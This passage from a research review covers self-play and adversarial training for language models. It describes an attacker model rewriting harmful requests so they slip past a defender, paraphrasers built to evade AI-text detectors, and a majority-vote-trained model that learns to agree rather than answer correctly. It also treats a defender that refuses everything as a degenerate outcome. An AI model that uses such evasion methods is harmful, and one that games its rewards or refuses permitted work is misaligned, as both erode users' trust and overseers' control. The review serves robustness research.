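| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.91 | 49.64 | 52.72 | 54.38 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.58 | 12.66 | 16.37 | 20.81 |

Training the judge helped most on open-ended tasks, where it accounted for about 40% of the gain, compared with 18% on tasks with checkable answers. It also kept J-Zero improving for at least ten rounds, while the version with a fixed judge levelled off after about three and R-Zero peaked at two. J-Zero's judge began as an existing reward model trained on preference data, although Chu and colleagues describe the method as needing no data. R-Zero had no such help, which probably explains some of J-Zero's lead over it. The researchers also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each method, which tends to inflate all the results.

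### When the solver's own answers become the key

Some systems use neither documents nor a trained judge. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the challenger only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The solver answers each question four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The solver earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches it. The challenger earns 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ. For programming problems, the challenger writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its code passes.

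| Accuracy (%) | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for correct format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Self-play, fixed challenger | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Self-play, challenger trained every five steps | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

Rewarding the model only for using the correct format produced 11.3 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but a much smaller share of the gain on multiplication. Training the challenger added between 1.4 and 4.8 points. These figures are averages of three runs, which typically varied by 1 to 2.5 points, and the researchers used the best test score from each run.

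Majority voting fails when the solver makes the same mistake repeatedly. One published question asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235. If most of its attempts did the same, 235 would be treated as correct and the right answer would receive no reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot correct such errors without outside help.

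*Co-RL* (2026) proves a version of this for questions where each answer is either right or wrong. Training with majority voting strengthens whichever answer the solver already gives more often, so its accuracy rises if it starts above one half and falls if it starts below. With five votes, the majority is correct 68% of the time if the solver is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the solver is right 40% of the time.

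Majority-vote rewards can also teach a model to make its answers agree rather than to make them correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that trained on science questions with these rewards and ended up answering 0 to unrelated problems. Its reasoning on one of them contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0 and received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

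Majority voting often works better than these examples suggest. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. Each training step combines many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the wrong labels are unrelated, their effects largely cancel. Flipping 30% of the labels at random shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. When the same share was flipped by a single rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, the update lost that direction.

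In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet the update raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of them. Training with true labels still produced better models in the end. Wilson and colleagues used an existing set of mathematics questions, whereas a challenger that is rewarded more when votes are split learns to produce questions that confuse the solver, and many of these may trigger the same misunderstanding. In that case, the errors would not cancel, which may be one reason why labels get worse during self-play. Label accuracy declined in R-Zero, and *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* reports that it also fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images.

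A small amount of human data can help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave the challenger up to five human-labelled examples at a time and also trained the solver on such examples. With a pool of about 11,600 examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero.

### What the tests measured

| System | Main tests |
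|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | Instruction-following |
| SPICE | Mathematics (7 of 11 benchmarks), general reasoning |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Multiplication, algebra, programming |
| WIST | Mathematics (7 of 11 benchmarks), general reasoning; separate tests in medicine and physics |
| J-Zero | Mathematics (7 of 14 benchmarks), general reasoning, instruction-following, open-ended writing |

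None of these studies used a standard reading test, in which the answer has to come from a passage the model can see. The best evidence about language comes from tests of instruction following. J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions, from 47.4 to 59.0. Following instructions requires a model to understand what the user wants, but the instructions are usually short and explicit.

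The mathematics scores depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 57.0 in the WIST study, 68.2 in the SPICE study and 75.6 in the J-Zero study. After training with SPICE it scored 78.0, which is 9.8 points above SPICE's starting score but only 2.4 above J-Zero's. Comparisons within each study are fairer, but much of the gain may come from answering in the expected format.

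None of the five studies tested the trained models on adversarial inputs, such as misleading inference examples, jailbreaks or prompt injections. SPICE came closest by testing later solvers on an earlier challenger's questions, but those solvers had trained against the same challenger. The questions were also hard because they required knowledge and calculation, so a model could answer all of them and still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

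## Does training on one kind of adversarial example protect against another in reading and inference?

The challenger-and-solver studies didn't test their models on misleading text. More direct tests come from two older tasks, reading comprehension and natural language inference, where researchers trained a model on one kind of adversarial example and tested it on another. Some protection usually carries over, but often much less than the results on familiar attacks suggest. Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is more useful than the absolute scores, which are out of date.

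### A distracting sentence moves to the front

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a test in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Its attack, AddSent, ends the paragraph with an added sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the added sentence was about an NBC division that handles foreign distribution and contained the false answer "Central Park".

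F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one. Under the attack, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when they saw one added sentence, chosen at random, so most of the altered examples were valid.

Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus automatically altered examples. They tested it on AddSent and on a version that put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers.

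| F1 of BiDAF | Original training | Retrained on added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentence at the end (AddSent) | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence at the start, new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points against the familiar attack but by only 4.9 against the changed one, about a seventh as much. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual false answers. AddSent used one fixed false answer for each type of question, such as "Jeff Dean" when the answer was a person. Because the researchers changed both the position of the added sentence and the false answers at once, the result doesn't show which shortcut mattered more. A model that had learned to notice the difference between "foreign" and "domestic" would have handled both versions of the attack.

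### Each new round of human attacks was still hard

Human attackers should be harder to predict than a program with a short list of false answers, which a model can easily memorise. Nie and colleagues collected *Adversarial NLI* in three rounds, so their results show whether training on earlier rounds protects a model against later ones.

| Accuracy of BERT (%) | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
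|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Guessing would score about 33%. This version of BERT scored zero on the first test because that test contains only examples that fooled it. In the later rounds, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family.

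Training on the first two rounds raised BERT's accuracy on the third by 4.6 points, which only brought it to chance. Adding examples from the third round raised it by another 12.7 points. Unfamiliar tricks may not explain the whole difference, since the third round also introduced new kinds of text and supplied more training examples than the first two combined.

The model may not have learned much about inference even from the rounds it trained on. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on all the data with the premises removed, leaving only the hypotheses. It did almost as well on the later rounds as the version trained with both, even though nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise.

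| Accuracy of RoBERTa (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

Much of what RoBERTa gained from training on the second and third rounds could therefore come from patterns in how people word true and false statements. These models are from 2019, so their scores can't be used to predict how current models would do.

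### Adversarial questions against ordinary ones

Nie and colleagues had no comparison group of writers who used the same passages without a model to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included one in the experiment reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and the first two also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

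The researchers then built three training sets of equal size, each with about 11,300 questions. For each passage where at least one question had fooled BERT, they put all the questions that fooled it in the first set. For the second set, they drew the same number at random from everything the BERT group had written about that passage, and for the third, they drew the same number from the ordinary group's questions.

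They tested the trained models on three adversarial datasets from an earlier project, in which other people had tried to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They also used twelve datasets from the 2019 MRQA competition, which cover areas such as news, trivia and biomedicine. The scores below are averages of their published results for RoBERTa, counting only answers that exactly match the correct one.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Three adversarial datasets | Twelve MRQA datasets |
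|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample of attempts to fool BERT | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Existing data plus those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Existing data plus random attempts | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Existing data plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

The benefit of adversarial training transferred from one adversarial dataset to another. It raised the average score by 8 or 9 points, even though the test questions came from different people writing about different passages, and two of the three test sets targeted models other than BERT. But on the MRQA datasets, a model trained on the successful attacks scored almost 6 points lower than one trained on ordinary questions.

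Training on the random attempts gave at least as much protection as training on the successful attacks, with a much smaller loss of accuracy elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model shapes the questions more than succeeding does.

One reason is that the successful attacks covered a narrower range of questions. BERT was apparently good at dates, so few questions about dates fooled it. In validation sets of about 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 random attempts and 50 successful attacks. A model trained on successful attacks therefore gets little practice with this ordinary kind of question.

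Wrong answer keys may be another reason. Checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions, and questions with wrong keys would be overrepresented among the successful attacks.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference, using only ten paragraphs as premises to keep the task small. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and at least three other workers checked every label.

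The main test used about 1,000 new hypotheses that NLI researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds but the worst after 20. By then, the model trained on attacks against a changing opponent reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. The model trained on attacks against an unchanging opponent scored in between. People scored 93.2%.

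The benefit extended to a model other than the one under attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the three datasets, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with data from attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with data from attacks on the changing one.

They attribute the advantage to variety. Writers who faced the changing model used more distinct word pairs and repeated themselves less from one example to the next. Their sentences also became more grammatically complex over the rounds, while complexity hardly changed in the other two groups. The labels in the adversarial data were also harder to predict from the hypotheses alone. A model given only the hypotheses scored about 70% on both adversarial datasets, against 75.4% on the ordinary one.

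However, the advantage disappeared outside the ten paragraphs. All three models scored about the same as the starting model on MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether a model treats shared words as a sign of entailment.

### Why the studies with human attackers disagree

Kaushik and colleagues found no clear benefit from adversarial data collection outside adversarial tests, while Wallace and colleagues recommend it for large datasets. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design.

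| | Nie | Kaushik | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | About 15 | About 3 | About 700 |
| Ordinary test, same passages | Not tested | Not tested | Worse at first, better later |
| Ordinary test, other material | About the same | Mostly worse | About the same |

Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and adversarial data was also behind ordinary data at that stage of the 20-round experiment. More rounds would give writers a reason to move on from a model's first few weaknesses. But attacks on the unchanging model also overtook ordinary data in the end, so retraining the opponent isn't the only thing that matters. With hundreds of examples per passage, writers produced enough variety even against a fixed model.

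The choice of test matters just as much. Wallace and colleagues' favourable result comes from new questions about paragraphs already used in training. On other material, they found no benefit either, but they didn't find the losses that Kaushik and colleagues did, perhaps because their model started from several large sets of ordinary inference data. Similarly, in the question-answering experiment, adding existing data to the random attempts reduced the average loss to less than a point.

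### Machine-written questions against live attackers

Human attackers are expensive, so Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a model to imitate them. Their system works as follows:

1. Take a Wikipedia passage and pick out phrases that could be answers.
2. Have a text generator write a question for each phrase. The generator learned from human-written questions, both ordinary and adversarial.
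3. Have six reading models answer the question.
4. Keep the question if at least five of them give the intended answer. Otherwise, replace the answer with one that at least two of them agree on, or discard the question if no two agree.

The generator copies the style of past attackers and gets no feedback on whether its questions fool the model they will train, so this isn't a game. The agreement check removes some of the hardest questions, because when all six models get a question wrong, they are unlikely to give the same answer.

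The researchers trained four versions of RoBERTa, each either building on the last or changing the synthetic data, and tested them in two ways. The first test used existing questions that people had written to fool an earlier RoBERTa model. In the second, new attackers wrote questions without knowing which version they faced, and earned a bonus for each valid question the model got wrong.

| RoBERTa's training | F1 on stored attacks | Success rate of live attackers |
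|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (SQuAD) | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| Plus 30,000 human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Plus 315,000 synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Plus 1.5 million more, from other passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on adversarial questions written by humans doubled the model's score on a fixed set of old attacks, but reduced the success rate of live attackers, who could see its answers and adapt, by only 3.1 points. Training on synthetic questions raised the score on the old attacks by only 4.9 points but halved the live attackers' success rate. The model's score on old attacks evidently did not reliably predict how well it would resist live attackers.

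The synthetic questions also improved general reading, with gains on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. On average, the largest version did slightly better on those datasets than the version with 315,000 synthetic questions, but live attackers beat it more often. If that difference isn't chance, better general reading doesn't guarantee better resistance to attack.

It is unclear how much of the protection came from the adversarial style of the questions and how much from their number. In a separate comparison, Bartolo and colleagues trained reading models on about 88,000 unfiltered synthetic questions each. The models scored 6.5 to 11.8 points higher on the stored attacks when the question generator had been trained on both adversarial and ordinary questions than when it had been trained only on ordinary ones. The style therefore mattered on stored attacks, but the live test had no matching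 comparison. Although the live attackers were new people, they had the same kind of passage and much the same task and incentive as the writers whose questions the generator had learned to imitate.

### Small changes that reverse the label

Large language models can now write such training data with a much simpler setup. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to make small changes to SNLI hypotheses so that the correct label changed, for example from entailment to contradiction. A collection of such near-copies is called a contrast set. Gemini didn't see the target model's answers, so the examples are designed to be difficult but don't target a particular model.

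Lin added 3,000 of them to SNLI's 550,000 training pairs and trained a small version of ELECTRA.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set used in training | 83.2 | 90.6 | 44% |
| New contrast set | 85.0 | 87.9 | 19% |
| Ordinary SNLI test | 89.0 | 89.1 | 1% |

The first row overstates the benefit, because the model was tested on the same 3,000 items it trained on and may have memorised some. The second row is a better measure of what it learned. Errors fell by 19%, a respectable improvement from examples that made up about 0.5% of the training data. This may also overstate the benefit, because a language model wrote both sets and they may share premises. Lin built the first set from SNLI's test data, so the ordinary test isn't independent of the training data either.

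Training corrected the model's answers on 4.70% of the examples in the new set but introduced errors on another 1.73%. More than half of the new errors were on neutral pairs. For instance, the retrained model treated boys playing with Legos as entailing that they are developing their spatial reasoning. Lin suspects that the contrast set made the model too ready to give a definite answer. If so, some of the apparent gain comes from a change in which answers the model favors, like the suspicious defender's preference for "contradiction".

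### A detector and a paraphraser that learn together

All the machine-written data so far came from programs that did not learn from the defender's mistakes. In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained both sides together, a detector to recognise AI-written text and a paraphraser to rewrite that text so that it would pass as human. Detecting AI text isn't the same as understanding it, but the experiment also tested the trained detector against an attacker from outside the game, which most studies of language games do not do.

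The training works like this:

1. Give a language model the openings of 160,000 human-written web documents and have it continue them.
2. Have the paraphraser rewrite the machine's text. Its reward is the probability the detector gives to a human author.
3. Train the detector on the human texts, the machine texts and the rewrites.
4. Repeat until the detector stops improving on separate test documents.

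If D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote text x, the detector minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_h)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_m))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_p))]$$

where x_h is a human text, x_m a machine text and x_p its paraphrase. The weight λ is 0.5 because there are two machine-made texts for every human one. If the detector gives a paraphrase a 0.9 chance of being human, the paraphraser earns 0.9 and the detector's error on that text is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. At a chance of 0.1, the paraphraser earns only 0.1 and the error falls to about 0.1. The paraphraser also gets a small bonus for varied output, which should discourage mode collapse.

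Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the outside attacker, asking it to make the text sound more human. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| AUROC, average of four datasets | No paraphrasing | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's trained detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
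| Log rank (a measure of how predictable each word is) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (an uncertainty statistic) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR did best against the paraphraser it trained with, and its score was 0.065 lower against the new one. Even then, it was as accurate as on unparaphrased text and well ahead of every other detector. Repeated rewriting by GPT-3.5 didn't defeat it either. Its lowest score was 0.763, on essays by non-native English speakers, where false accusations are a particular worry.

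This is the best evidence here that training a defender against one attacker can protect it against another. It is weaker evidence that the contest itself helps, because the rival detectors had not trained on paraphrases. A detector trained on a fixed collection of paraphrases might have done as well as RADAR.

GPT-3.5 was also an unseen attacker that did not exploit the detector's weaknesses. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) compared ordinary paraphrasing with paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores. Ordinary paraphrasing made machine text easier for RADAR to detect, but guided paraphrasing significantly reduced RADAR's detection rate.

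### Newer detectors and larger models

Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, studied a different kind of transfer, to text from unfamiliar sources. They trained two BERT-based detectors on one collection, RAID, and tested them on two others. One detector, GAN-BERT, also trains against a generator, which turns random noise into imitations of BERT's internal representations, not text.

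| Accuracy (%) | RAID (trained on) | CHEAT (academic abstracts) | M4 (mixed sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| GAN-BERT | 95.7 | 83.6 | 76.1 |

The adversary made almost no difference on familiar text but added 7 to 10 points on unfamiliar text. A comparison limited to RAID would have missed this benefit. GAN-BERT was still unreliable, though, mistaking more than a fifth of the human texts in both new collections for machine writing.

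Much larger models resist some older attacks but are not generally robust. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. An older attack based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases fooled them at most 1.15% of the time. When another language model rewrote each text using feedback from failed attempts, it fooled GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases and Llama in 61% to 100%.

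Some of those successes may be invalid. A language model judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning, and Sultana and colleagues noticed that Llama sometimes approved short fragments of the original. A spam message without its sales pitch is arguably no longer spam. Even allowing generously for such cases, near-perfect resistance to the older attack did not indicate resistance to the newer one.

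### Protection follows the skill

Training on adversarial examples transferred most clearly to independent tests when both required the same skill. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without the *Adversarial NLI* data, then tried it on "stress tests" that each targeted one weakness.

| Accuracy of RoBERTa (%) | Without adversarial data | With adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
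| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |

Numerical reasoning improved by 18.5 points. The human writers often relied on it, using it in 38% of the examples the researchers analysed from the first round and 32% from the second. The adversarial data made no real difference on the negation and word-overlap tests, which append an irrelevant true statement to the hypothesis. Writers had little reason to do this.

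Kaushik and colleagues' results fit this pattern. DROP, one of the twelve MRQA datasets, requires numerical reasoning, and its creators also collected it adversarially. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of the random attempts to fool BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on DROP after training on those attempts and 24.4 after training on ordinary questions, although the ordinary questions gave a better average score across the twelve datasets. AdvEntuRe's simple negation rule likewise helped most on test pairs with negation.

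Training on adversarial examples from a few passages may not be enough to protect a model against other kinds. In Wallace and colleagues' adversarial data, shared words were less closely linked to entailment. Of the hypotheses that took nearly all their words from the premise, 47.3% were entailed, compared with 54.2% in the ordinary data. HANS tests whether models rely on this link, and the model trained on the adversarial data did no better on it than the one trained on ordinary data.

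On these tasks, adversarial training therefore gives useful but partial protection against new writers, new wording and even a new paraphraser, as long as they exploit a weakness the training covered. It gives little protection when the model could beat its training opponent by relying on a cue that the next attacker can remove, such as the position of a sentence.

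## Does an equilibrium between attacker and defender guarantee a robust defender?

RADAR held up against an unfamiliar paraphraser, but nothing in its design explained why, or which others it would withstand. For safety games, Liu and colleagues prove that if an attacker and a defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including prompts no attacker has sent. The proof is sound, but it covers a simpler game than the one their models played, and those models still failed on many attacks.

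### One model in both roles

In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both roles. A round runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives a seed request from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless requests with similar wording. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, for example, and its harmless counterpart asks for one that reads public government files.
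2. The attacker reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. A harmful request should become harder to recognise but keep its aim, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The defender, which is the same model with different instructions, sees only the rewritten request. It also reasons in private before it responds.
4. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
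5. These three labels set the rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles.

The defender's reward has two parts. It gains an amount h if its response is harmless and loses h if the response is harmful. It also gains an amount f for refusing a harmful request or for not refusing a harmless one, and loses f for the opposite mistakes. If h and f are both 1, the totals are:

| Defender's response | Harmful request | Harmless request |
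|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Safe answer | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite amount, plus separate rewards for using the correct format and for preserving the seed's intent.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses a simpler reward, between −1 and 1. A harmful response scores −1, a safe response scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores exactly 0 whatever the request. Let V be the defender's average reward, y any prompt, and π_A* and π_D* the two players' strategies at equilibrium. Then

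$$r(y, \pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*, \text{refuse}) = 0$$

It is easiest to read this from right to left:

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0. At equilibrium, the defender can't gain by switching to that strategy, so its average must already be at least 0.
2. Suppose some prompt draws a harmful response, which scores −1. An attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's average down to −1.
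3. At equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by switching to another prompt. No such prompt can therefore exist.

The argument covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because it requires only that the attacker could send them. Liu and colleagues therefore consider self-play a principled route to safety. A defender trained on a fixed list of attacks has no similar guarantee for prompts outside the list.

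### What the proof needs

The guarantee requires an exact equilibrium. If each player could still gain 0.1 by switching strategies, the defender's average reward could be as low as −0.1, and the attacker might be overlooking a prompt that would lower it by another 0.1. The defender could then average −0.2 on that prompt, which would allow a harmful answer one time in five and a refusal the rest of the time. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium or comes close to one, and players who keep responding to each other's latest strategy can cycle without settling on one.

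The guarantee holds only if the attacker can send any prompt, but in training it starts from a seed prompt, is penalized for drifting from a reference model, and has only one message to succeed. The attacker also gets a separate reward for preserving the seed's intent. This interferes with the third step of the proof, because the attacker might avoid sending a prompt that would beat the defender if it would reduce that reward.

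The equilibrium guarantees a robust defender only if the judge labels answers correctly. The theorem concerns the reward, so if WildGuard labels a harmful answer as safe, a defender can be at equilibrium and still give that answer.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) also points out a gap in the theorem itself. Language models sample their responses, so the reward for a prompt is an average. A defender that gave a harmful answer (reward −1) a third of the time and a good answer (reward 0.5) the rest of the time would average 0, which satisfies the inequality. This can happen only on prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because on any other prompt the defender would gain by replacing the harmful answers with refusals. *MAGIC* uses a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker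 sends it, so every response it might give is safe. But a model in training gets no practice on prompts it never receives, so this equilibrium is likely to be even harder to reach.

### A defender that refuses everything

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that an equilibrium defender may be safe but useless. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, meaning prompts for which no safe response scores above 0. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, and it has no reason to change because any other response would score 0 or less. The attacker has no reason to change either, because a refusal scores 0 against any prompt, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

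They contrast this defender with an "oracle" that refuses malicious prompts and gives the best possible help with everything else. Against the same attacker, the oracle also scores 0. The two defenders differ only in how useful they are on harmless prompts, which this attacker never sends, so the game does not reward the model for becoming the helpful one. Their payoffs are equal, as they must be at any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, although La Malfa and colleagues call them the lower and upper extremes of the defender's payoff.

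The always-refusing defender is consistent with the theorem, since it never says anything harmful. So proving convergence to an equilibrium would not be enough to recommend the resulting model.

### When refusing has a price

This objection applies to the reward in the theorem, where a refusal always scores 0. In actual training, the defender loses f when it refuses a harmless request, and half of the seeds are harmless. With h and f at 1 again, three simple defenders would score as follows:

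| Defender | Harmful half | Harmless half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Gives full help with everything | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The defender that refuses everything is not at equilibrium, because it could double its score by answering the harmless requests. This would still be true if the attacker were free to ignore its seeds. The attacker would then send this defender only harmless requests, and the defender would score 0 by refusing them and more by answering them.

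This assumes that the defender can tell the two kinds of request apart. If the attacker made them look identical, refusing everything would score 1 on average and full help would score 0. A cautious answer that was safe in either case would also average 1, so refusing everything would again be one of the best strategies. The penalty removes the useless equilibrium only to the extent that the defender can recognise a harmless request in suspicious wording.

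The theorem also changes under this reward. The defender can still guarantee itself at least 0 by refusing, so at equilibrium its average score on every prompt is at least 0. This rules out a defender that always gives a harmful answer to some harmful request, which would score −2, but not one that gives a harmful answer to a harmless request, which scores 0, the same as a refusal. Setting h higher than f would rule out that case too.

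A stronger conclusion follows if the defender can respond perfectly to every request. It could then guarantee itself the maximum score of 2, so no prompt could average less than that at equilibrium. The defender would have to refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one safely, every time. This would address both the always-refusing defender and Wen and colleagues' point about averages. But it assumes the defender can always work out what a request is really for, which is much of what the training is supposed to teach.

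### Opponents that share their weights

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns the training. Because the attacker and defender are the same network, every update for one role also changes the other. In simplified form, the change to the shared parameters θ after a round is proportional to

$$r\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)$$

where r is the defender's reward, y_D its response and y_A the attack. This is REINFORCE applied to both roles at once, without a baseline. If the defender wins, r is positive, so the model becomes more likely to give that response and less likely to write that attack. If the attacker wins, the signs reverse. The model then becomes more likely to write the winning attack and less likely to give the harmful response.

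Two separate models would learn the same lessons, each in its own parameters. In a shared model, the two changes are added together, and a step that helps the defender alters the attacker's expected reward by roughly

$$\eta\; \nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D$$

where η is the size of the step and the gradients are the directions that would most improve the attacker and the defender. Take a model with only two parameters. If the defender's direction is (1, 0.5) and the attacker's is (−1, 0.5), their product is −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, and a defender step with η at 0.1 costs the attacker about 0.075. With other directions the product could be zero or positive.

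La Malfa and colleagues expect the attacker and defender updates to interfere with each other and leave the model mediocre in both roles. The model would then mostly become consistent with itself, with an attacker too weak to expose the defender's worst mistakes. They add that the shared model learns to avoid attacks it can already resist, but any sensible attacker would do that, even without sharing parameters with the defender.

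The formula alone doesn't show how bad the interference is. La Malfa and colleagues' notation leaves out the different instructions that the model receives in each role. A large model can behave very differently under different instructions, so it may be able to keep the roles separate.

Self-RedTeam's results contain some evidence of interference. When Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of attacks from partway through training, Llama-3.1-8B had refused to write 25.3% of them. They attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, which "leaks" into the attacker's role. A copy of Llama that developers had modified to stop it from refusing still refused to write 7.2% of its attacks. Before training, that copy refused only 1.4% of toxic requests in a standard test, so its attacker probably learned some of its refusals from the defender's training. But Qwen2.5 models of three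 sizes refused at most 0.11% of the time, so sharing parameters doesn't always have this effect.

Liu and colleagues chose a shared model partly because two separate models would need roughly twice the memory. They also wanted the model to find and correct its own weaknesses instead of adapting to the attacks an outside attacker tends to use.

### How much did self-play add?

The 95% improvement that Liu and colleagues report is the best case among their 14 benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's failures on undisguised harmful requests fell by about that much, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests were much harder. On the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, the same model's failures fell by about two-thirds, from 67.5% to 21.4%, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's fell from 86.6% to 53.9%.

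The most useful control is a defender trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues trained both versions with and without the chat data that preserves the model's ability to hold open-ended conversations. The table gives averages for the five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, and the copy of Llama with its refusals removed. The figures for the largest Qwen model come from an earlier version of the paper.

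| Average of five models (%) | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks and chat data | Self-play and chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on WildJailbreak | 82.8 | 57.6 | 35.0 | 49.2 | 38.0 |
| Failures on HarmBench attacks | 31.7 | 15.2 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| Failures on DAN | 52.0 | 23.7 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 25.6 |
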